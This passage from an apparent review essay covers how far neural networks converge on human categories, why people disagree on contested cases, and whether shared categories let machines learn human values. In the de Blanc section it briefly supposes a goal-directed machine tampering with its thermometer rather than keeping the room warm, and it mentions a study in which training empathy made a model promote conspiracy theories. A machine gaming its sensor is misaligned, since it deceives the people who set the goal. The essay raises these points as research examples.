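Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of image and language networks. It reduced the correlation between the global score and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. The correction barely affects the shared-neighbour measure because the chance level of that measure does not depend on the size of the network. With 1,024 items and ten neighbours, the chance level is 10/1,023, or about 1%. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which things are near which, but not on the distances between them.

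### Whether the correction goes too far

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction can remove a real trend. The threshold tends to follow whichever pair of layers has the highest chance score, even if the best real match is between other layers. Suppose a small network scores 0.30 with a threshold of 0.10, and a large one scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25. The corrected scores are 0.22 and 0.20, so the large network looks slightly less similar. But if the large network's best match came from layers with a chance level of only 0.10, correcting those layers alone would give 0.33.

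Shi and colleagues tested this on four families of language model, each in several sizes. The table shows the correlation between a model's size and its global similarity to image networks.

| Family | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they fixed the layers in advance, at the middle or the end of each network, the corrected trend kept its original direction in all four families. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question. Two of the families have only three sizes, too few for a reliable trend. The trends also depended on how the data were prepared. For BLOOMZ, leaving out a step that Huh and colleagues had used changed the middle-layer trend from 0.70 to −1.00 for the global measure and from 0.84 to −0.92 for shared neighbours. So even the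 result that both sides accept may depend on technical choices.

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue that the real contrast is between which items a network links and how far apart it puts them. They connected all the items in each network's map with the shortest possible set of links and counted the links that two networks shared. This count still rose with capability after the correction, but the rise faded when the links also had to match in length. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared links join an item to its nearest neighbour, so this global measure mostly repeats the local one.

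The agreement about neighbours is also modest. Shi and colleagues compared the ten nearest neighbours in test sets of different sizes. With 256 images, a typical image network and language model shared 9.1% of neighbours, against 3.9% expected by chance. With 16,384 images they shared 0.85%, against 0.06% by chance. The larger set is a finer test, because a husky's ten nearest neighbours may be assorted animals in a small set and mostly other huskies in a large one. Networks trained on pictures and on text therefore agree more than expected by chance, but they share few of the closest matches.

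### A shared world, shared data or a shared design

Networks might agree because they learn about the same world, perhaps by finding the same natural latents. They might also agree because people produced their training data, or because engineers build most networks in the same way.

The best evidence that shared design makes models similar comes from untrained networks. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 14 language models with one another on 800 reasoning problems, then repeated the comparison with untrained copies whose internal numbers were random. The untrained networks were more alike than the trained ones on both a global similarity measure (0.864 against 0.612) and neighbour overlap (0.592 against 0.435). Chance effects can inflate global scores, but the neighbour result makes them unlikely to explain the whole difference. The untrained networks'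 similarity must come from their common design and the problems themselves, and training reduced it.

Usama and Chang also found that, except in mathematics, the models were more alike on problems that most of them got wrong than on problems that most got right. Two networks can therefore be similar without either being correct. But shared design does not easily explain why an image network and a language model place matching pictures and captions near the same neighbours, because nothing in an untrained network connects a photograph of a husky with the word "husky".

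Shared data could explain why networks become similar. People decide what to photograph, put the interesting thing in the middle and describe it in their own categories, so pictures and text already reflect some of the same human choices before any network is trained on them. Some of the image networks that Gröger and colleagues tested had learned from human category labels or captions. Others had learned from images alone, but people had chosen to make most of those images too. Usama and Chang cite a 2025 study by Zeyu Li and colleagues as showing that overlap in training data and tasks causes networks to become similar.

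The measurements by Shi and colleagues also fit this explanation. They included copies of one Pythia model that had the same design and training text but different random starting points. As the test set grew, the copies' neighbour overlap stayed almost constant, while the overlap between image networks and language models fell by about nine-tenths. Networks seem to agree on finer details when they share more than data drawn from the same world, but this comparison can't separate the effect of shared training text from that of shared design.

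The children's footage offers a partial test, because nobody composed it as a photographer would. Aw and colleagues measured how well each network's internal activations could predict activity in the higher visual areas of human and macaque brains. Training on children's footage instead of the usual video lowered their own network's best score by about 2%, compared with 10% for V-JEPA 2. For at least one design, then, most of the match with brains did not depend on carefully chosen video. But the children lived among toys and furniture that people had made and arranged, so their footage still reflected human choices.

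A cleaner experiment would change one factor at a time. Researchers could place cameras and microphones in a forest, record at random moments, and train networks of different designs on either the pictures or the sounds. They would exclude text because people write it. They could then repeat the training in simulated worlds where they choose what causes what. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it alone accounts for the results, after correcting for chance.

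| Networks compared | Shared world | Shared human-made data | Shared design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different designs, random forest recordings | Alike | Not alike | Not alike |
| Different designs, people's photographs and captions | Alike | Alike | Not alike |
| Same design, simulated worlds with different causes | Not alike | Not alike | Alike |

Most existing comparisons resemble the middle row, where the shared-world and shared-data explanations predict the same result. The forest recordings would distinguish them, although people would still choose where to put the equipment. Researchers could also ask people to pick the odd one out of three forest scenes and compare their answers with the networks'. If the networks agreed with one another but not with people, the world would have led different machines to the same nonhuman categories.

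## Agreement on typical cases and disagreement on contested ones

Most of the comparisons between networks used ordinary things. Nearly everyone calls a husky a dog, so a network that groups huskies with other dogs agrees with people about a typical case. In contested cases, competent people disagree with each other, as they do about whether chess is a sport. A learner might match people on thousands of typical cases and still disagree with them on the contested ones.

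### Borderline members

McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, asked 30 students whether each of 540 things belonged to a category. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and that a cucumber is not, but they disagreed about bookends. When they answered the same questions again a month later, they changed their minds about borderline items like bookends up to 22% of the time, according to a textbook chapter, *Nature of Categories*.

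People may therefore disagree because they have different settled views, or because they have no settled view. Hampton, Aina and colleagues (2012), in *The Rumsfeld Effect*, asked students about 132 items in six categories and repeated the questions two weeks later. Among students who could answer only yes or no, 58% of answers about chess were that it is not a sport. If each student had answered at random with those odds both times, 51% would have repeated their answer (0.58² + 0.42²). In fact 83% did, so most had a settled view that differed from many of their classmates'.

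Some disagreements about contested cases follow a pattern. In *When Intensions Do not Map Onto Extensions*, Hampton and Passanisi describe a study in which people fell into two groups. One group counted darts, chess and billiards as sports about 80% of the time, but hiking only 40% of the time. The other group did the reverse.

Hampton and colleagues also tested whether people know which of their answers are likely to change. They let some students answer "unsure" and checked whether the remaining definite answers were more stable. For general knowledge they were, with consistency rising from 82% to 90%. Consistency barely differed for categories (83.2% against 83.6%) and did not improve for personal ethical beliefs. Comparing different people's answers, or asking the same people twice, is therefore a better way to find contested cases than asking each person where they feel uncertain.

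### One threshold, two kinds of case

Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, uses one model to explain both agreement and disagreement. A person judges how similar a thing is to a central idea of the category and counts it as a member if the similarity passes a threshold. Because the judgement and the threshold both vary, the probability of counting it as a member rises smoothly with similarity. The model fits the 1978 data well, across 482 items in 17 categories.

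The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates a similar curve with the word "tall". Suppose people's thresholds for calling a man tall average 180 cm, with a standard deviation of 5 cm.

| Height | Probability that a person says "tall" | Probability that two people give the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| 180 cm | 50% | 50% |
| 185 cm | 84% | 73% |
| 190 cm | 98% | 96% |
| 195 cm | 99.9% | 99.7% |

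Now suppose that thresholds in another town average 185 cm. Nearly everyone in both towns calls a 2-metre man tall. But 69% of people in the first town and 31% in the second call a 182.5 cm man tall, and two people, one from each town, give the same answer about him only 43% of the time. A test of only very tall and very short men would not reveal the difference. Agreement on typical cases shows that two learners have roughly the same idea in mind, but it is little evidence of where either sets the boundary.

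### How many versions of a concept there are

People also differ about common animals. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) gave each of 1,799 Americans one animal or politician, such as a finch. The participants then saw 36 pairs of other animals or politicians and chose which of each pair was more like the one they had been given. They saw every pair twice and gave the same answer 88% of the time.

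A program then grouped participants who answered alike. Like the model that sorted blocks by their causal powers, it favoured a few large groups over many small ones. It allowed for the 12% of answers that people changed, so it did not create a new group for every careless answer. It found 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician.

Some versions of a concept must be too rare to turn up in a sample. To estimate how many, Marti and colleagues borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have missed. A simple version of it is:

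total ≈ groups found + (n − 1)/n × (groups of one person)² / (2 × groups of two people)

If 100 people form 10 groups, of which 4 contain one person and 2 contain two, the estimated number of groups in the population is 10 + 0.99 × 16/4, or about 14. When many groups contain only one person, sampling more people would probably reveal more groups. Marti and colleagues conclude that even a common noun has at least 10 to 30 versions of its meaning in the population. The probability that two randomly chosen people share a version ranged from 14% to 70% for animals and from 13% to 33% for politicians.

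The participants also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with each answer. They tended to say about two-thirds, whether the true figure was near zero or near 80%. Most believed they were in the majority even when almost nobody agreed with them. Someone writing an instruction for a machine is likely to make the same mistake and leave a word unexplained because its meaning seems obvious.

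However, a version of "penguin" in this study is a set of judgements about what penguins are like, not a list of which birds are penguins. Scientific American's *People Differ Widely in Their Understanding of Even a Simple Concept* notes that nobody confuses penguins with albatrosses. People disagree about whether penguins are heavy, perhaps because few have lifted one. So the study shows that people can agree on a category's members but disagree about which things are similar, as the learners who sorted the eight blocks did. It does not show how often people disagree about membership.

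People who agree about which things belong to a category may still disagree about why. Hampton and Passanisi asked people how typical various things were of a category and how important various features were to it. People who gave similar answers about typicality were not especially likely to give similar answers about features. Such differences can lead to disagreement about new cases. If one person counts football and tennis as sports because they involve exercise, and another because they involve competition, they will probably disagree about whether competitive video gaming is a sport.

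### Typicality in language models

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, tested more than 40 language models using data from the 1970s studies on 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture and birds. They took each model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside it, and used a standard program to divide them into as many groups as there were human categories. They compared the two sets of groups by mutual information, corrected for chance like the adjusted Rand index, with a perfect match scoring 1.

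Every model did better than chance. Scores averaged about 0.45 for a model's input embeddings and about 0.55 for its best layer. Size mattered little. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, at least as high as models 100 times its size.

The models captured typicality much less well. People think a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin is. Shani and colleagues ranked items by how close their embeddings were to the embedding of their category's name, then compared this order with people's ratings. Identical orders would give a correlation of 1. BERT reached 0.38, but most models that generate text were below 0.15. The layers that separated the categories best tended to preserve typicality worst.

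In Hampton's model, typicality and membership depend on the same similarity, so a learner that orders the items differently should also have different borderline cases. The study does not test this directly, because it measured distances between words rather than the models' answers. The word "penguin" could be closer to "bird" than "robin" is simply because of the texts in which the words appear, and a model might still rate robins as more typical if asked. The study also had no access to the embeddings of closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

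Shani and colleagues also conclude that models organise concepts more efficiently than people but lose nuance. They score a set of groups by adding the information that the groups preserve about individual items to the average squared distance of items from the centre of their group. Lower scores are better, and the models' groups always score lower than the human categories. But the program that formed the models' groups chose them to keep those distances small, which gave them an advantage over human categories that were not chosen that way. The result is therefore weak evidence that human and model categories serve different purposes.

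### Language models on contested cases

Newer studies compare models' answers directly with people's and find less agreement on cases that people themselves dispute. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 language models with human coders who had labelled the same texts. In the studies where the coders were fairly reliable, the models' average agreement with a coder fell from about 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on ambiguous ones. The models also disagreed with one another much more on the ambiguous texts.

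The paper concludes that much of the disagreement comes from the texts or the coding instructions rather than from errors peculiar to the models. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026) supports this. It re-examined 442 answers that the original labels had marked as model errors. Its researchers judged 205 of them to be borderline and relabelled 90 of those (44%), compared with 6 of the other 237 (2.5%). A machine marked wrong on a contested case may have given an answer that a competent person would also give.

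Agreement also depends on how finely the categories are divided. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) asked experts and models which sense of a word a sentence used. With finely divided senses, the experts' agreement with one another was 0.60 after correcting for chance, and their agreement with the best models was about 0.55. The models came within the experts' range of disagreement only when the researchers merged the senses into broader ones that the experts agreed on.

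These results may not mean that models are simply unsure where people are unsure. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) found that models can contradict one another confidently on borderline items. It asked models to sort claims by whether a program that checks an AI agent's work could verify them. The models' agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.99 on clear items but collapsed on borderline ones, where one model tended to count too many claims as checkable and another too few.

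The instructions did not allow hedging, so the models' confidence may partly reflect the test. But uncertainty explains less well why each model leans consistently one way. Like the two towns, the models seem to have different thresholds, which a test on clear cases can't reveal.

### Boundaries that depend on what people want to protect

More evidence about causes can settle some contested cases, but not those where people agree on the causes and differ in their priorities. If people disagree about whether a mushroom is poisonous, they can find out what it does to the body. But suppose a food additive keeps everyone's bread fresh and gives 1 person in 1,000 a week of headaches, and two officials accept these figures and the causal claims behind them. One calls the additive harmful because she wants to protect the few people who are sensitive to it. The other wants to keep bread cheap and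 doesn't call the additive harmful.

Values can affect whether a patient is treated as dead even when people agree on the patient's condition. Suppose two hospitals define death as permanent loss of consciousness and agree that a patient has a 98% chance of meeting that definition. One thinks that treating a living patient as dead is 99 times as bad as the opposite mistake, so it requires a probability of 99/(99 + 1) = 99%. The other thinks it is 19 times as bad, so it requires 19/(19 + 1) = 95%. Only the second hospital would treat the patient as dead.

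Better scans could remove this disagreement by raising the probability to nearly 100%, but they could not settle whether permanent loss of consciousness is death. American law requires the whole brain to have permanently stopped working, while British practice is based on the brainstem. Some philosophers think that a person has died once consciousness can never return, even if the body still breathes unaided. People who hold any of these views can agree on what has happened in the patient's brain.

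Consent and cheating both have contested cases. A person who clicks "I agree" under 40 unread pages has made a choice without knowing what it covers. A student who asks a language model to tidy the grammar of an essay wrote the essay but had help. People can agree on these facts and still disagree about whether there was consent or cheating. A teacher who mainly wants fair marks may call the help cheating, while one who mainly wants students to learn to argue may not mind.

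In the 2008 essay *Unnatural Categories*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people draw some category boundaries based on their values, so a learner can't find those boundaries from the structure of the world alone. On this view, a learner that tracked every cause perfectly could still lack some human categories.

The philosopher Joshua Knobe found that values affect how people use even words that seem purely descriptive, such as "intentionally." In his best-known experiment, a company's chairman who cares only about profit approves a plan after hearing that it will also harm the environment. Most people say that he harmed the environment intentionally. When the plan will instead help the environment, most say that he did not help it intentionally. His aim is the same in both stories, so a machine that classified acts as intentional by the agent's aims alone would classify one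 of them differently from most people.

Knobe, Sandeep Prasada and George Newman (2013) later described "dual character concepts", which have a descriptive side and an evaluative one. Someone who runs experiments for a living but does not care about the truth is a scientist in one sense, but people are willing to say that in another sense this person is not a true scientist. Evidence about what someone does all day can settle the descriptive question much more easily than the evaluative one.

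### Whether moral categories follow real clusters

Some philosophers reject this contrast between moral categories and natural ones. Boyd, who proposed that natural kinds are clusters of properties held together by a mechanism, argued in 1988 that moral goodness is such a cluster too. Friendship, cooperation and the satisfaction of people's needs tend to support one another, so a society that has some of them is more likely to have the others.

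The capacity to suffer is probably the clearest candidate for a category that learners with different values would share. Jeremy Bentham argued in the eighteenth century that how we treat animals should depend on whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk. An animal that can suffer tends to guard its wounds, avoid places where it was hurt and give up food to escape an injury. If one state causes all of these behaviors, a learner that predicts animals well has a reason to represent that state, whatever the learner values. Disagreement about whether lobsters can suffer would then come mostly from not knowing enough about lobsters.

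This reply works for some disputes. People who change their minds about lobsters after reading about nervous systems were treating the question as factual. But knowing whether a creature can suffer doesn't settle how much suffering makes an additive harmful, or whether reading someone's diary wrongs them if they never find out. A person who objects to reading the diary wants to protect privacy as well as comfort.

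The two views disagree partly about what would happen if people shared all the relevant facts. If their answers converged, the boundary would look like a discovery about the world, whereas any remaining disagreement would have to come from something else, most obviously values. Real disputes seldom test this, because people who disagree about values usually disagree about facts too.

A machine might instead learn the boundary by watching people, as it could learn the legal age of adulthood. When people draw the boundary in different places, however, the machine can learn from their behaviour that the case is contested and who is on each side, but not a single boundary.

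### The share of contested cases

How much this affects a machine's overall agreement with people depends on how often contested cases come up. Suppose a test has 950 typical cases and 50 contested ones. Machine A agrees with people on 99% of the typical cases and 60% of the contested ones, so it agrees on 940.5 + 30 = 970.5 of the 1,000 cases, or about 97%. Machine B does slightly better on the typical cases and worse on the contested ones.

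| | Typical cases | Contested cases | Overall, 5% contested | Overall, 50% contested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine A | 99% | 60% | 97.1% | 79.5% |
| Machine B | 99.5% | 50% | 97.0% | 74.8% |

The test barely distinguishes machine A from machine B, but if half the cases they encounter are contested, A's agreement falls to about 80% and B's to about 75%. Scoring the contested cases separately would help only a little, because with just 50 of them, a measured score of 60% would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 46% to 74%.

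Strong optimization can raise the share of contested cases even if the world stays the same. Imagine 1,000 business plans, of which 950 are clearly honest and 50 are contested. A manager who picks one at random has a 5% chance of getting a contested plan. Suppose that 1% of the honest plans and half of the contested ones would make over a million pounds, perhaps because rivals have already tried the obvious honest ideas. A machine that searches for plans this profitable will find about 9.5 honest ones and 25 contested ones, so 72% of its options are contested. At that share, machine A would agree with people about 71% of the time. Similarly, tax advisers who look for the cheapest lawful arrangement end up with schemes that nobody had thought to classify.

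New technology can also raise the share by separating features that used to go together. *Similarity-Based Categorization and Fuzziness of Natural Categories* (Hampton, 1998) describes an experiment in which people heard about a fruit from an orange tree that looked and tasted like a lemon because of special growing conditions. Only a third said it was really an orange. Similarly, a third said the offspring of two zebras was still a zebra after a special diet had made it look and behave like a horse. Oranges and zebras are easy to classify when ancestry, looks and behaviour agree.

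Suppose a category depends on three features that always occur together. Then there are only two kinds of case, one with all three features and one with none, and both are clear. If technology lets each feature vary by itself, there are 2³ = 8 kinds, and 6 of them are mixed. With five features, 30 of the 32 kinds are mixed. Not every mixture will be common or hard to classify, but all are new. The encyclopedia uses the term "open texture" for the general problem of new things that seem to fit no existing category.

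Mechanical ventilators created cases in which people could disagree about whether a patient was dead. Before hospitals had them, when a person's brain stopped working, their breathing and then their heart soon stopped too, so it hardly mattered which of these counted as dying. A ventilator can keep the heart beating after the brain has permanently failed. In 1968 a Harvard committee proposed classing such patients as dead, and many countries have since adopted some version of that rule.

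Decisions of this kind can also reduce the share of contested cases. Marti and colleagues mention that in 1893 the US Supreme Court ruled that a tomato is a vegetable for tax purposes, although botanists classify it as a fruit. A machine could learn the ruling from customs officers' later behavior, but before 1893 it would have found only disagreement between importers and officials.

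## Whether shared categories carry human values over to a machine

In 1893, importers and customs officials could ask a court whether the duty on vegetables covered tomatoes. If a machine's goal refers to one set of categories and the machine begins to describe the world with another, it can face a similar question about what its goal covers, but there may be no authority to settle it.

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), de Blanc imagines a machine that knows only classical physics and whose goal is to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. It then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects. It cannot tell which states of the room to prefer until it restates its goal. Its designers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of what its sensors report, since the sensors stay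 the same. But they care about the room, not the reading, and the machine might learn to tamper with the thermometer.

De Blanc's solution is to translate each state in the new model into the old one. The translation φ gives the probability that a new state s corresponds to each old state o. The value of s is then the average of the old values, weighted by those probabilities:

V(s) = Σ φ(o | s) × U(o)

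He looks for a translation that lets either model stand in for the other. If we translate a state from the new model into the old one, predict an action's result there and translate that result back, we should get nearly what the new model predicts.

He tested this on a machine whose model of the world was a corridor with four locations, and which gave the right end a value of 1 and the other locations 0. He then replaced the model with one that had five locations. The best translation his program found matched each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one, so the right end still had a value of 1 and the other locations had 0. It matched the new middle location about equally with the old second and third.

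The goal carries over because the ends of a corridor are easy to recognise. Suppose the goal had been to stand at the third of the four locations, which had a value of 10. The same translation would give the fourth of the five locations a value of 10 and the middle one about 5. That is right if the person who set the goal wanted the machine next to the right end, but wrong if they wanted it by a light switch two steps from the left end, because the switch is now at the middle location. The translation depends only on the structure of the two models, so it leaves out the reason for the goal. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models.

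### When a machine merges two human categories

The machine's variables keep all the information in the human categories if the machine can compute each category from them. For example, if a person values each working block at 5, the learner who sorted the eight blocks into four piles can value each block in two of the piles at 5 and each block in the other two at 0.

A machine that merges two human categories can't do this. Suppose that a machine packing food has one category for small brown mushrooms, and that 30% of them are poisonous. A person gives each poisonous mushroom a value of −10 and each harmless one a value of 0, but the machine can attach only one value to the group. The value with the smallest average squared error is the mean:

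0.3 × (−10) + 0.7 × 0 = −3

The machine's estimate of −3 is 7 too high for the poisonous mushrooms and 3 too low for the others. Asking people to rate more mushrooms would only increase the machine's confidence in that estimate.

The error affects what the machine does. If it could pack something else worth −2, it would throw away all the mushrooms, including the harmless ones. If the alternative were worth −4, it would pack them all, including the poisonous ones. A person who could tell them apart would pack the harmless ones in both cases. The average is also correct only for mushrooms picked at random. If the machine looks for the cheapest mushrooms and 80% of those are poisonous, their true average value is −8.

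A rough distinction recovers much of the loss. Suppose the machine learns to recognise poisonous mushrooms by smell and is right 90% of the time about each kind. Given 30 poisonous mushrooms and 70 harmless ones, it would flag 27 of the poisonous ones and 7 of the harmless ones. The flagged mushrooms would have an average value of −7.9, and the rest −0.45. Learning this distinction would help a machine that has to predict who falls ill, even if no one tells it about poison.

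A category can also be too narrow. Rane and colleagues describe a self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian, and they attribute the death to the system having no concept of someone crossing the street away from a crosswalk. A rule about people crossing the street could not protect someone the machine did not place in that category.

### Values about things people cannot see

In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth argues that most human values concern hidden variables in people's own models of the world. For example, we want strangers to be happy, not just to look happy, even though we will never find out whether most of them are.

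Wentworth imagines a machine that shows someone pictures from different possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In some of these worlds there is a massacre, which the person notices, and ranks the world low for, only if the pictures include a news report of mass graves. The machine may conclude that people object to reports of massacres. It could ask people to rank its actions instead, but they can't foresee all the consequences, and some actions may involve things they have no category for. For example, a thinker from before modern science would have had trouble judging a plan for genetic engineering.

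People's behaviour can't fill this gap completely, because their choices can't show how much they care about the happiness of people those choices don't affect.

The machine also has to decide whose model to use. The human model may predict badly, but the machine's own may lack the variables that people value. Wentworth thinks this is manageable for trees, because examining one tree helps to predict others, so even an alien would probably recognise the pattern. But if someone values the happiness of ghosts, that value may not refer to anything in the world.

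People revise their values when they stop believing in something those values depend on. Suppose a woman leaves food out for her grandfather's ghost and then stops believing in ghosts. She might stop leaving food, continue because the custom brings her family together, or decide that what she had always wanted was to remember him. Each is a reasonable way to revise her value, and a machine can't tell which she would choose by comparing her old model of the world with a better one. It would have to learn how she thinks such changes should go, perhaps by asking her.

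Similar categories don't remove this difficulty. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) reviews evidence that separately trained models arrange words, images and sounds in similar ways. It notes that "dragon" has nearly the same neighbours in English and Portuguese, such as the words for "serpent" and "monster", although dragons don't exist. A machine trained on text could therefore have a category of ghosts that closely matches ours, and a value about ghosts would still have nothing to apply to.

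In an old experiment, someone warms one hand and cools the other, then puts both in the same water. The water feels cold to the warmed hand and hot to the cooled one. A machine told to keep a bath pleasantly warm therefore needs information about the bather as well as the water.

### Inferring what people want from what they do

Many proposals for teaching machines human values rely on watching people. Inverse reinforcement learning, for example, infers a person's goals by finding goals that would make their behaviour sensible. It usually assumes that the person understands the situation correctly. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) shows how this assumption can lead to wrong conclusions about values.

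In one example, a woman called Alice wants coffee. She prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but the bakery is in a closed courtyard that she can reach only through an unlocked building. Alice treats all buildings as obstacles, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows about the unlocked building will conclude she prefers fast food.

An example shows how an observer can do better. Suppose Alice makes three trips. On the first, the bakery is on an open street and she goes there. On the other two, it is in the courtyard and she goes to the restaurant. Suppose also that someone who can reach both places picks the one they like less 10% of the time. If Alice knew about the unlocked buildings, the three trips would have a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 if she prefers the bakery and 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 if she prefers the restaurant. An observer who assumed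 she knew and began undecided would be 90% sure that she prefers the restaurant.

Now suppose that the observer allows a 40% chance that Alice doesn't know about the buildings.

| Alice prefers | Knows about the buildings | Probability beforehand | Probability of the three trips | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | 0.3 | 0.009 | 0.0027 |
| Bakery | No | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1800 |
| Restaurant | Yes | 0.3 | 0.081 | 0.0243 |
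| Restaurant | No | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0200 |

The two rows for the bakery add up to 0.1827 out of a total of 0.227, so the observer is now 80% sure that Alice prefers the bakery. The evidence is the same, but the observer has also considered what Alice believes about buildings.

Rane and colleagues also give a formula for how much ignoring a person's concepts can cost. It limits the difference in performance between a machine that allows for the person's picture of the world and one that doesn't:

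difference ≤ γ × R / (1 − γ)² × d

Here R is the largest reward, γ is how much each step counts relative to the one before, and d measures how far the person's expectations about the results of actions differ from the truth, on a scale from 0 to 2. If γ is 0.9 and R is 1, the limit is 90 × d, so small misunderstandings could lead to large losses. But the limit is a maximum, and actual losses may be smaller. With these numbers, total reward always lies between −10 and 10, so two machines' totals can't differ by more than 20. The formula therefore adds nothing once d is above about 0.22, because 90 × d is then more than 20.

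Simulations by Rane and colleagues provide better evidence. They built grid mazes in which some walls had gaps that a simulated person might not notice. When the person preferred a goal that they could reach in only one of three mazes, the usual method of inferring goals assigned a high probability to the other goal. A method that inferred goals and concepts together identified the correct one.

The researchers then showed the same paths to 100 people. In three of the four cases, at least 98% correctly judged which goal the simulated person preferred, and in the hard case 70% did. Their answers correlated at 0.97 with those of the method that accounted for concepts and at 0.76 with those of the usual method, though each correlation is based on only four cases. The instructions told participants that people might not notice the gaps, and that everyone would go to their preferred goal if they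 thought they could reach it. So people can reason about someone else's concepts when prompted, but the experiment doesn't show how often they do so unprompted.

The machine's categories are better than Alice's here because it can tell locked buildings from unlocked ones, but it still needs to represent her cruder category to understand her. Similarly, a doctor needs to know that a patient thinks antibiotics cure colds to understand that the patient asking for them may just want to get over a cold.

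### Teaching values to learners with more or less human similarities

In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2023), Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested more directly whether human-like categories make values easier to learn. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or going to a concert with one's daughter. People rated the actions from 0 to 100 on ten qualities, including morality, fairness, honesty and difficulty. Other people rated how similar the two actions were in each of the 1,225 possible pairs.

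The researchers then obtained similarities for the same pairs from 20 language models. They measured each model's alignment with people as the correlation between its similarities and people's, which ranged from 0.06 to 0.40. They gave a simple learning program one model's similarities as its only information about how the actions were related. At each of 1,000 steps, the program chose from 10 actions and received a noisy version of the human rating as a reward. It learned from 25 of the actions, and the researchers then tested it on the other 25 without further feedback.

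Their theory predicts that similarities between taught and new actions matter more than similarities among the taught ones. Suppose that two taught actions each have a rating of −3, on a scale where 0 is neutral, and the new action is equally similar to both. The program's prediction for the new action is

s × (−3 − 3) / (1 + t)

where s is the similarity between the new action and each taught one, and t is the similarity between the two taught ones. If people judge s to be 0.6 and t to be 0.5, a learner that agrees with them predicts −2.4. One that takes s to be 0.2 predicts −0.8, and barely objects to the new action. One that gets t wrong by the same amount, taking it to be 0.1, predicts −3.3, which is a smaller error.

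The results fit this prediction. For morality, the correlation between a model's alignment and the program's average rating on new actions was 0.63. It rose to 0.77 when the researchers measured alignment only between taught and new actions, and fell to 0.50 when they measured it only among the taught ones. For eight of the other qualities, the correlation on new actions ranged from 0.23 to 0.61. The exception was difficulty, where closer alignment brought no benefit on new actions. The researchers suggest that how hard an action is depends too much on the individual.

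Correlations were weaker during learning, from 0.08 to 0.36. For morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty, better-aligned programs chose slightly more actions with ratings below 50. Wynn and colleagues found that most of these actions were rated just below 50, and that the same programs made fewer very bad choices. The evidence that better-aligned learners need fewer steps comes from simulations with artificial ratings. Below a certain level of alignment, a learner did worse than one that treated every action as unrelated to the others.

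A control experiment shows how much the similarities matter. The table compares two programs that learned morality ratings, one using people's similarity judgments and the other using similarities based on the length of each description.

| Similarities | Average rating while learning | Bad choices while learning, out of 1,000 | Average rating on new actions | Bad choices on new actions, out of 1,000 |
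|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's | 80 | 38 | 71 | 18 |
| Length of the description | 44 | 594 | 52 | 438 |

People may have judged actions as similar partly because the actions seemed equally wrong. The similarities would then already contain some of the moral judgement that the program had to learn, so this would partly be a test of shared values rather than shared categories.

### Why more alignment does not always help

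Closer alignment with human similarity judgements doesn't always make learning easier. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, compared 491 image-processing models with over 425,000 of these judgements. Models with high alignment were best at few-shot learning (learning a new category from a handful of examples), but models with low alignment did better than those in the middle.

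They explain this with a teacher who describes a new object by saying which of two familiar objects it is more like. Suppose the student would disagree about a fraction ε of these answers. Each answer then carries 1 − H(ε) bits of information, where

H(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

If ε is 10%, the student needs about 1.9 times as many answers as one who always agrees, and if it is 25%, about 5.3 times as many. At 50% the answers carry no information. Above 50% they become useful again, because a student who knows that most answers are reversed can reverse them.

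This explains the pattern in theory, but the poorly aligned models may have learned well for another reason, such as having useful features that people don't use when they judge similarity. Nearly all the models of some designs had low alignment but learned well. Alignment predicted only about 20% of the variation in learning from a single example. It predicted less for pictures of clothes, and even less for handwritten digits, which don't look much like the photographs used to measure alignment.

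A developer who makes a machine's categories somewhat more human-like could therefore make it worse at learning from people, at least for a while. Success at learning from people is weak evidence that a machine shares their categories, since a model can learn quickly without sharing them.

### Predicting how a taught value spreads

These experiments tested simple learners or image models. Wynn and colleagues also gave their task to nine chat models, which hardly ever chose an immoral action, so the task could barely distinguish the models. Tests of newer models need to detect subtler failures.

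Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, studied what else changes when developers teach a model one value. They cite evidence that training a model to be more empathetic can make it more likely to promote conspiracy theories. They took 66 values from the document in which Anthropic describes how its models should behave. They then trained four open models on 49 of these values, one value at a time, using two training methods, and measured how all 66 changed.

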